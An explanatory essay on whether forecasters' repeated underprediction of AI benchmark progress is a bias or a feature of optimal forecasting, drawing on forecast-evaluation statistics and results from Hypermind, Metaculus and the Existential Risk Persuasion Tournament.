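# Is the systematic underprediction of AI capability jumps a bias or an optimal forecast?

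## What does it mean to say that forecasters underpredict AI progress?

In 2022, superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. An AI system reached that level that month.

The forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that subject experts in the tournament gave the same outcome an 8.6% chance. The researcher who announced that OpenAI's model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, for 35 points out of 42, had also underestimated AI progress. In a post quoted in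 *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, he recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

AI forecasting means predicting, in numbers that can be checked later, how capable AI systems will be by some date. In much of the record so far, outcomes have exceeded forecasts. Some observers think the forecasters are at fault, while others think good forecasts of a fast and uneven technology would have a similar record. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because people use "underpredict" to mean several different things.

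### What people forecast, and how

Most of the checkable forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that developers and evaluators use to score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts from and 1 matches that of human experts, so a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1. The evaluator METR publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

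Forecasters usually predict the record, meaning the best score that any system will have reached by a given date. Because a record cannot fall, the range of possible outcomes is lopsided, with nothing below today's score and often much room above it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that is the largest standing effort to collect such forecasts. Panelists sometimes give a single number, but more often they give a 25th percentile, which they expect the outcome to fall below in a quarter of cases, along with a median and a 75th percentile. For events that either happen or don't, they give a probability. The "median expert" in headlines is therefore the median of the panelists' medians. A mean or median of many people's forecasts is called a consensus forecast.

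Forecasters also predict when AI will reach a milestone. In Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a website where anyone can forecast, 284 people gave a median date of April 2026, with half of their probability between February 2025 and March 2028. The form of the question can change how far apart people seem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But when LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, the three groups' medians were all between 3 and 3.5 hours.

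Whether a forecast counts as an underprediction also depends on how the question is resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland put a 2% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, and 40% by 2030. The 2% was low mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, and that formal validation could take several years. Mayland's 2% may well be judged an excellent forecast, even though progress in this area exceeded almost everybody's expectations.

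### Who the forecasters are

"Forecasters" covers people with rather little in common. LEAP's 339 domain experts are computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, so an "expert" forecast of a coding score may come from an economist. The panel's 60 superforecasters mostly earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on geopolitics, which is a different trade from extrapolating test scores. LEAP also surveys some 1,400 members of the public. None of them spends very long on it: a survey has five or six questions, and the median expert takes 44 minutes, or about eight minutes a question. (Superforecasters take roughly twice that.)

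Respondents to open forecasting surveys are self-selected. The publication AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents to its survey of forecasts for 2025 mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of them held the atypical view that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Some forecasters overpredicted progress. In Todd's tally of the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underpredicted it most, AI experts underpredicted it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress was also slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and raised that to around 75% when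 more data came in.

### A miss is not yet a bias

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that progress beat the forecast. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, was 62% and the best score was 82%, an error of +20 points. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, an error of about −7 points. For dates, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so that an early arrival also counts as positive. When a forecaster gave probabilities, the natural measure of surprise is the tail probability, such as the 2.3% for the Olympiad, which is the chance they had assigned to a result at least as high, or as early, as the one that occurred.

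The single number an honest forecaster should give depends on how errors are penalized. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the standard result. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the conditional mean, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the best forecast is the conditional median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Suppose that year-end scores of 30%, 40% and 80% are equally likely. The mean is 50% and the median is 40%, and either can be the right forecast, depending on the penalty. Gneiting complains that people who ask for a "best prediction" rarely say which they want.

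A miss is little evidence that a forecast was bad, as a fair die shows. The conditional mean of a throw is 3.5. A forecaster who says 3.5 before every throw is always wrong, because no face has that number, but no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. The expected squared error is 2.92 for 3.5, compared with 3.17 for always saying 4 (which is exactly right one time in six) and 9.17 for always saying 6. The errors from forecasting 3.5 range from −2.5 to +2.5 and average zero.

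A forecast is biased if its expected error, given the information the forecaster had, is not zero. Someone who predicts 3 before every roll of a fair die is biased, because the rolls average 3.5 and the errors therefore average +0.5. Single rolls vary so much that it takes about 47 of them for an average error of 0.5 to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance. There are few AI forecasts to test this way, and their errors aren't independent, because a good year for AI tends to raise many scores at once.

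The information a forecaster has matters as much as their average error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls a forecast ideal relative to a body of information when it makes the best possible use of that information. Two people who know different things can both make ideal forecasts in this sense, even if one misses by much more. If somebody secretly swaps the die for one numbered two to seven, the errors of a forecaster who predicts 3.5 will average +1. That isn't a fault at first, because the forecaster has no way to know about the swap, but it becomes one if they still predict 3.5 after a seven comes up.

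Even a real bias need not come from faulty judgement, and behavioural bias is only the part that does. In the example above, a forecaster who is asked for the median and correctly reports 40% will still fall ten points short on average.

The corresponding standard for probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in 43 of the events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% comes true, and the Olympiad result could have been that one. The result is still weak evidence for the domain experts' forecast, because they gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An onlooker with no prior preference should now favour the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1. Several independent results in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

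### Three claims that share a word

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress" on benchmarks such as MATH. "Systematically" could mean at least three things here.

It might mean that forecasters undershoot the large jumps. Most of the anecdotes, including the Olympiad, support only this claim. It is the weakest charge against forecasters, because somebody picked the cases after seeing how they came out. The die forecaster, for example, undershoots every four, five and six. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that extreme events look underpredicted even when the forecast is calibrated. A critic who wanted to use the jumps as evidence against forecasters would have to work out how far an optimal forecast would have undershot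 them, then show that the real forecasts undershot them by more.

The claim might instead mean that forecasts are too low on average, which is a much more serious criticism. In that case, the mean error (outcome minus forecast) would be positive across questions chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. The die forecaster's mean error is zero in the long run. Testing for an average shortfall requires the whole list of questions, including those where forecasts were too high. For example, it would be misleading to count Cybench but leave out SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters overshot. The questions should also span several years, because a dozen benchmark scores that all rose in the same surprising year are closer to one observation than to twelve.

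Another complaint is that forecasters revise too slowly. Forecasters who already use everything they know cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. A long run of upward revisions from the same people on the same question is therefore a reason to suspect that they are revising too slowly, though a single one is not. Checking this requires repeated forecasts and some account of the news that arrived between them. LEAP has begun to collect the forecasts. Its panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. We cannot tell from those figures alone whether these revisions were too small for nine months of AI news.

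Predicting too little progress on average and updating too slowly are separate errors. A forecaster might update promptly after every new model and still predict too little progress on average, for example by reporting medians. Another might be right on average over a decade but always update too slowly, so that their forecasts are too low while progress speeds up and too high while it slows down.

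### Two answers

One answer is that forecasters should have known better, because the scores were public, the trends could be extrapolated, and some people read them better than others did. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who ran an early series of benchmark forecasts, makes this case against forecasters on the platform Hypermind. The true score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell far outside their predicted range, as it had the year before. They had forecast a month after Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, when Steinhardt's predictions were already public, and did notably worse than either. If people with the same evidence or less did better, uncertainty about the future doesn't explain their error well. Steinhardt concludes that they "really were making a mistake".

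The other answer is that forecasters made the best forecast available for a very uncertain future, and progress then turned out to be near the fast end of the plausible range. Slower progress was a real possibility in 2022, so a forecast that ignored it would have been worse at the time, even if it looks good now. Defenders of this answer can add that the tournament's participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They overpredicted green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for air capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the outcome was 0.01 million.

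Todd's explanation of his own misses gives some support to both views. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and he often forecast halfway between the two possibilities. If one trend leads to a score of 30%, the other to 60%, and both are equally likely, then 45% is the conditional mean, even though it is certain to be off by 15 points. On that account he did nothing wrong. But Todd also admits that he hadn't fully appreciated a point of arithmetic that anyone could have checked at the time: with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

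## Why does the best possible forecast undershoot large jumps?

When Todd forecast halfway between two trends, he treated them as equally likely. A large jump is usually the less likely outcome, and the best forecast then falls further short of it. Suppose a benchmark's top score has a 20% chance of rising 40 points this year because of a breakthrough, and an 80% chance of rising 5 points without one. The conditional mean is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points. If the jump comes, a forecast of 12 is 28 points too low, and if it doesn't, the forecast is 7 points too high. These errors average zero, because 0.2 × 28 and 0.8 × 7 both equal 5.6.

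If the penalty is the squared error, a forecaster who knows only these odds can't do better than to forecast 12. The expected penalty is 196 for a forecast of 12, 245 for a forecast of 5, and 980 for a forecast of 40. Someone who forecasts 40 every year will still be exactly right about one year in five, and in those years will look much wiser than someone who forecast 12.

The optimal forecaster in this example is too high four years in five, but an optimal forecaster can also be too low most of the time. If there were an 80% chance of gaining 15 points and a 20% chance of gaining nothing, the mean would again be 12, and the forecaster would be too low by 3 points in most years and too high by 12 in the rest. Counting how often forecasts were too low is therefore a poor test of bias, because the sizes of the errors matter too.

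### Why forecasts vary less than outcomes

The general result takes three short steps. Write Y for the outcome, m for its conditional mean given what the forecaster knows, and f for any other forecast that uses the same information. E stands for the probability-weighted average over the outcomes that are still possible. The error of f splits into two parts, Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f), and squaring and averaging gives

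E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − f)² + 2(m − f) × E[Y − m].

The last term is zero because m is the average of Y, so Y − m averages zero. The forecaster can't change E[(Y − m)²], the uncertainty that remains after using all the information. The remaining term, (m − f)², is never negative and is zero only when f equals m, so the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error. This term is the added error in the die example, where forecasting 4 instead of 3.5 added 0.5² = 0.25 and forecasting 6 added 2.5² = 6.25.

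The error of the best forecast, e = Y − m, must be uncorrelated with the forecast m. If high forecasts tended to be too low, for example, a forecaster could improve them by raising them, so they would not have been the best available. The error averages zero given whatever the forecaster knows, which includes m, so m × e also averages zero. For the same reason, the error is uncorrelated with anything else the forecaster knew at the time, such as the benchmark's age or last year's gain.

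Finally, the outcome is the forecast plus the error, Y = m + e. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

Var(outcome) = Var(forecast) + Var(error).

The variance of the error can't be negative, so across many questions, optimal forecasts vary no more than the outcomes they predict. This is the variance bound. The two variances are equal only if the forecaster makes no errors. Otherwise, the best forecasts are bunched more closely together than the outcomes, so they can't be as extreme as the most extreme outcomes.

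Economists have used the bound to detect forecasts that move too much. In an efficient market, a share's price should be the best forecast of the discounted value of its future dividends. Robert Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes* (1980) compared real stock prices with the values that later dividends would have justified, after removing the trend from both. The justified values were very stable and smooth compared with the actual prices. If prices were optimal forecasts, they should have varied less than the justified values.

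### Two regressions on the same data

Suppose we plot many questions on a chart, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The slope is the covariance of forecast and outcome divided by the variance of the forecast. Because the error is uncorrelated with the forecast, that covariance equals Var(forecast), and the slope is 1. The line also passes through the origin. Gains average 10 points when an optimal forecaster predicts 10, and 30 points when they predict 30.

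In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969), Mincer and Zarnowitz turned this into a test that economists still use. The test is to regress outcomes on forecasts and check whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they were too close together.

If we swap the axes and regress the forecast on the outcome, the covariance is the same, but we divide it by the variance of the outcome. The slope becomes Var(forecast)/Var(outcome), which is below 1 for anyone who ever makes an error.

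Surveys in the 1950s found that firms' reported expectations generally underestimated the changes that took place. Researchers who regressed expectations on outcomes got slopes that were positive but below 1, which seemed to show that business people were bad at forecasting. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, showed that perfectly rational expectations would give the same result, so the low slopes were not evidence that firms were too timid. He credited the explanation to unpublished work by Bossons and Modigliani.

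Suppose the variance of the optimal forecasts is 0.4 times the variance of the outcomes. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100, of which the forecasts account for 40 and the errors for 60. When an outcome is 20 points above the mean, the forecast averages 0.4 × 20 = 8 points above it, which is 12 points too low. When an outcome is 20 points below the mean, the forecast averages 12 points too high. But when these same forecasts are 8 points above the mean, the outcomes also average 8 points above it.

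These averages are exact if forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, which is close to what Muth assumed. With lumpier outcomes, the relationship can be curved, but the best-fitting straight line has the same slope. In the normal case, when an outcome is 20 points above the mean, optimal forecasts average 8 points above it, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Fewer than one in a hundred of those forecasts would be 20 or more points above the mean, so we should expect even good forecasters to almost always predict less than the whole jump.

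Stretching the forecasts to correct the shortfall would make them less accurate. Multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by 2.5 would make the forecasts match the outcomes on average at every level of outcome, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, but it would also raise the expected squared error from 60 to 150. That is worse than ignoring all the evidence and forecasting the mean every time, which would give an expected squared error of 100.

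An optimal forecaster passes the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, but so do some inferior ones. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) shows how to build an example. If we halve each optimal forecast's distance from the mean and add the right amount of random noise, regressing outcomes on the new forecasts still gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With the numbers above, however, the expected squared error rises from 60 to 80. The effect is much the same as giving an optimal forecaster less evidence. So when the slope is 1, we can take forecasters' numbers at face value, but they may still have overlooked evidence they could have used.

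### Forecasts made further ahead

The ratio of the variances depends on how much the forecaster knows, and people generally know less about the more distant future. Patton and Timmermann prove that the variance of optimal forecasts never rises as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster who makes a prediction in October knows everything they knew in January and more, so the October forecast can't have a larger expected squared error. The variance of the outcome is the same in both cases and equals the variance of the forecast plus the expected squared error, so if the January error is larger, the January forecast must have a smaller variance.

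They illustrate their tests with a simple model of quarterly US inflation, in which half of any departure from the average survives into the next quarter. The ratio of forecast variance to outcome variance is 0.5² = 0.25 one quarter ahead, about 0.06 two quarters ahead and 0.004 a year ahead. If inflation comes in 2 points above average, the optimal forecast made a quarter earlier will typically have been half a point above average, and the one made a year earlier almost exactly average. If AI forecasters are using their information well, their long-range forecasts should likewise miss the biggest jumps by more than their short-range ones do.

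The proof assumes that forecasters want to minimise squared error, or another penalty for which the mean is the best forecast, so the result need not hold for people who report medians. It also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and the way each value relates to earlier ones stay the same over time. Record scores on AI benchmarks can only rise, so they break this assumption. Patton and Timmermann show that much of the result still holds when comparing forecasts of the same outcome made at different dates. For AI, that means comparing January's and October's forecasts of the same year-end scores, rather than one-year forecasts from 2022 with three-year forecasts from 2024.

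Real forecasters have failed this kind of test. Patton and Timmermann examined the "Greenbook" forecasts that Federal Reserve staff made between 1981 and 2000, for horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. For one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, whereas optimal forecasts vary less. Their combined tests rejected optimality for both measures of inflation and for GDP growth, while the usual regressions of outcomes on forecasts often did not. However, central-bank staff often forecast on an assumed path for interest rates, which may differ from the path they expect.

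### Judging forecasters by the jumps

People usually ask how good a forecast was after a crash, a flood or a sudden advance in AI, and seldom after an uneventful year. They therefore see the optimal forecaster mainly when the errors are large and all in one direction. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Honest forecasts look bad on the cases that get attention, so a forecaster who wants to look good on those cases has a reason to exaggerate. Scrutiny after a disaster can lead to criminal charges. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which the public had not been warned about. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

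To show how badly selection can mislead, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from a component that a well-informed forecaster could see in advance, and the rest was noise. They compared three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster reported the visible component, which is the conditional mean. The "unconditional" forecaster always said 0. The "extremist" also saw the visible component but always added 2.5 to it, a very large bias.

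| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist does better on the top 5%. Those outcomes average about 2.06. By the second regression, the perfect forecasts for them average a third of that, or 0.69, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for them average 3.19, which is only 1.1 too high.

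The illusion weakens when the future is easier to predict. With the same bias and the same cut-off, the extremist scores better only if less than about 39% of the variance is predictable. A critic could reply that AI benchmark scores follow fairly smooth trends, so good forecasters should have predicted most of the movement and been only slightly surprised by even the largest jumps. How much an optimal forecaster would have undershot depends on how predictable progress was, and the theory alone can't settle that.

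Selecting cases by their outcomes distorts real comparisons as well as simulated ones. Lerch and colleagues tested four statistical models on US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters could drift over time beat a simpler one with fixed parameters. When they kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth or the highest inflation, the simpler model did better. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. More recent information can't really have made the forecasts worse, so selecting the quarters by outcome must be producing the pattern.

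Lerch and colleagues cite work by Denrell and Fang on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, in which the forecasters who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Similarly, someone who predicted a large jump in AI may have understood the technology better than everyone else, or may predict large jumps every year. We can tell which by checking their forecasts for years without large jumps.

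### Sorting by forecast instead

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. Its example is a supermarket that forecasts the sales of some 10,000 items. Every item that sold nothing on a given day looks overpredicted, because expected sales can't be below zero. This would be true even of the best possible forecasts, so it can't be evidence against them. But if the forecasts are good, the items forecast to sell five should sell five on average, though some will sell none and others twelve.

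The same remedy works for the benchmarks at the start of this section. Suppose there are 200 of them and forecasters can now tell which are more promising. The chance of a 40-point jump is 35% for each of the 100 promising benchmarks and 5% for each of the other 100. Benchmarks that don't jump gain 5 points. The conditional mean is 17.25 points for the promising group and 6.75 for the other. If jumps come as often as expected, there will be 40, with 35 in the promising group and 5 in the other.

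These forecasts look biased when the benchmarks are sorted by outcome. The average forecast was 15.9 points for the 40 benchmarks that jumped, which was 24 too low, and 11.0 for the 160 that didn't, which was 6 too high. The apparent bias disappears when the benchmarks are sorted by forecast, because the promising ones gained 17.25 points on average and the others gained 6.75, exactly as predicted. Knowing more about the benchmarks reduced the average shortfall on the jumps from 28 points to 24, but removing it would take near-certainty about which benchmarks will jump.

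For events that either happen or don't, the usual way to check calibration is to group them by forecast. If the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, its conditional mean is the probability that the event happens. Anyone who gave less than 100% to an event that then happened "underpredicted" it, so forecasters will seem too low on every item in a list of milestones AI has reached. A fair check must also include the events that forecasters rated just as unlikely and that didn't happen.

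Grouping all the cases by forecast is different from scoring only the high forecasts, a method that forecasters can exploit. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to compare two forecasting systems on heavy rain. If it scores only the hours with at least 20 mm of rain, the best strategy is to forecast as though heavy rain were certain. If it scores only the hours for which one particular system forecasts at least 20 mm, the people running that system can avoid the comparison by forecasting 19.9 mm.

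A critic may still have good reason to care more about jumps than about quiet years. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to give extreme outcomes more weight when forecasters supply only a single number, but Taggart later found one. The squared error splits into two scores, one for values below a chosen threshold and one for values above it. On either score, no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest mean. In the original jump example, with a threshold of 20 points, the upper score gives a forecast of 12 a penalty of 400 in a jump year and 0 otherwise, or 80 on average. A forecast of 40 gets 0 in a jump year and 1,000 otherwise, or 800 on average. Someone who always predicts a jump still does well in jump years but is now penalized for the false alarms.

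### Why an average shortfall needs another explanation

Optimal forecasters should undershoot the jumps, overshoot the stalls and have a mean error of zero. The variance bound therefore can't explain forecasts that are too low on average. Having less information makes the best forecasts bunch around the mean, but it doesn't lower the mean. In the example with 200 benchmarks, the 40 large positive errors and the 160 small negative ones cancel exactly, and the errors would still cancel if the forecasters couldn't tell the two groups apart.

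The variance bound, which makes good forecasts less extreme than outcomes, therefore can't explain an average shortfall on questions fixed in advance. The shortfall could still come from chance, from forecasters reporting something other than the mean, or from a change in the pace of progress that they couldn't have foreseen. Anyone defending the forecasters has to argue for one of these explanations.

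If forecasts are optimal, their errors are unrelated to anything the forecaster knew. The errors should therefore average zero both over the whole list and within any group we could have picked out beforehand, such as coding benchmarks or benchmarks less than a year old. Forecasts that were consistently too low for new benchmarks and too high for old ones would not be optimal, even if the errors averaged zero overall. If results were above forecast even on the benchmarks where scores moved least, something was lowering all the forecasts.

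Mincer and Zarnowitz faced much the same question about economic growth. They knew that good forecasts underestimate changes, and they had eight sets of forecasts for 1953 to 1963 from business economists, banks, corporations and financial magazines. Of the 64 forecasts for years in which gross national product rose, 43 were too low. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 43 or more being too low would be 0.4%. This overstates the evidence, because different groups were often forecasting the same year.

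To find out where the errors came from, they split the mean squared error into three parts:

(mean error)² + (1 − slope)² × Var(forecast) + (1 − r²) × Var(outcome).

The slope comes from regressing outcomes on forecasts, and r is the correlation between the two. An optimal forecaster's error contains only the third part, the noise that nobody could have predicted. An average shortfall counts toward the first part, regardless of how spread out the forecasts are.

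Mean error made up a large part of the mean squared error for several of the forecasts. One group predicted that consumer spending would grow by an average of $6.5 billion a year, but it grew by $12.9 billion, and the mean error accounted for 63% of that group's mean squared error. The variance bound requires predicted changes to vary no more than actual ones, but they varied more in six of the nine series of forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined in detail, although mistakes in the preliminary data that forecasters used may explain some of this. Optimal forecasts would also have underestimated the changes, but these forecasters did so mainly because of "a conservative prediction of growth rates in series with upward trends".

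## How far did forecasts made before 2025 fall short?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the record score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so we can check the results for an average shortfall as well as for missed jumps. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first year's results.

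| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests how well vision systems classify images altered to fool them. When the contest opened, the record was 6.9% on MATH and, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, 44% on MMLU.

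The mean error was +11.6 points, but only +3.0 without MATH. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would expect one result in ten to fall outside such an interval, either above or below.

A single model, Google's Minerva, caused the miss on MATH. Its results came out on the day of the forecast deadline and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high. The timing does little to excuse the miss, though, because the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so a score they expected to take about four years took less than one.

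Steinhardt considered whether these forecasters were just careless or badly paid. The average payout was about $20 a question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. But Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had published his own forecast for MATH, and the outcome was even further outside what he expected. Lifland replied that he hadn't reached the limit on that question and his prediction was "quite poor". On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the outcome. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, which used software without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

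Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers expected even less than he did.

### Did the second round go better?

In July 2022, after the first results came in, Steinhardt published probability distributions forecasting the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. Metaculus users forecast the same two scores. MATH reached 69.6%, at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at his 66th. His median was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better.

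The Hypermind forecasters improved only on MATH, where the outcome was within their range. They missed badly again on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods, Minerva's and that of a model called Chinchilla, should already give 74.2%.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters had not. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin, consisting largely of two good forecasts by one researcher who hadn't published comparable distributions the year before. Steinhardt stresses how small the sample is.

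His reasoning is also some evidence in his favour, because he published it in advance. For MATH, he had listed several likely improvements and said it was easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The gain was 18 points by his reckoning and came mostly from sources on his list, although he had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data.

Both of the 2023 records relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. One commenter on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* had taken part in both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A few people therefore already knew at least part of what surprised the other forecasters.

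### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked more people about the same benchmarks and looked further ahead. Its 169 participants worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy.

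The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each AI question. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which is ambiguous. For the benchmarks, they are most likely tail probabilities, meaning the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, because the probability of any exact score would be tiny. Steinhardt's account of the experts' forecasts for MATH in 2024 fits this reading. Their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a tail probability of 21.4% would put the outcome in the high 80s. In August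 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the 2024 score was 88.9%. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted a year, so the figures are most naturally read as the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

A calibrated forecaster's tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% in the long run, so they average 50%. All eight in the table are below 50%, but they are less extreme than the misses of 2021. On this reading, the three benchmark scores were inside both groups' 90% intervals, though barely inside the superforecasters', and only the Olympiad result was beyond the superforecasters' 95th percentile. All four outcomes also benefited from the same few years of rapid progress in language models, so they are far from independent evidence.

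In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thought some forecasters may have run out of time to take account of Minerva's result. By the final stage the result was available to them, and they raised their forecasts a good deal, but the forecasts were still too low.

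A more enthusiastic crowd on Metaculus overestimated progress on QuALITY, a benchmark where the tournament's participants had underestimated it. *Question answering on long texts by 2025* (elifland, 2022) asked for the best score on the benchmark's hard questions by January 2025. The crowd of 36 forecasters predicted 80.6 and the question resolved at 69.7, an error of −10.9 points.

The participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air each year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and both forecasts were far too high. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both climate technology and AI,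 which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate but less accurate on AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across the resolved questions.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions. But on MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted about 50%, which was worse than either group's forecast. The pooled result doesn't show how participants compared with the trend rule on the AI questions alone, which is the comparison that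 matters here.

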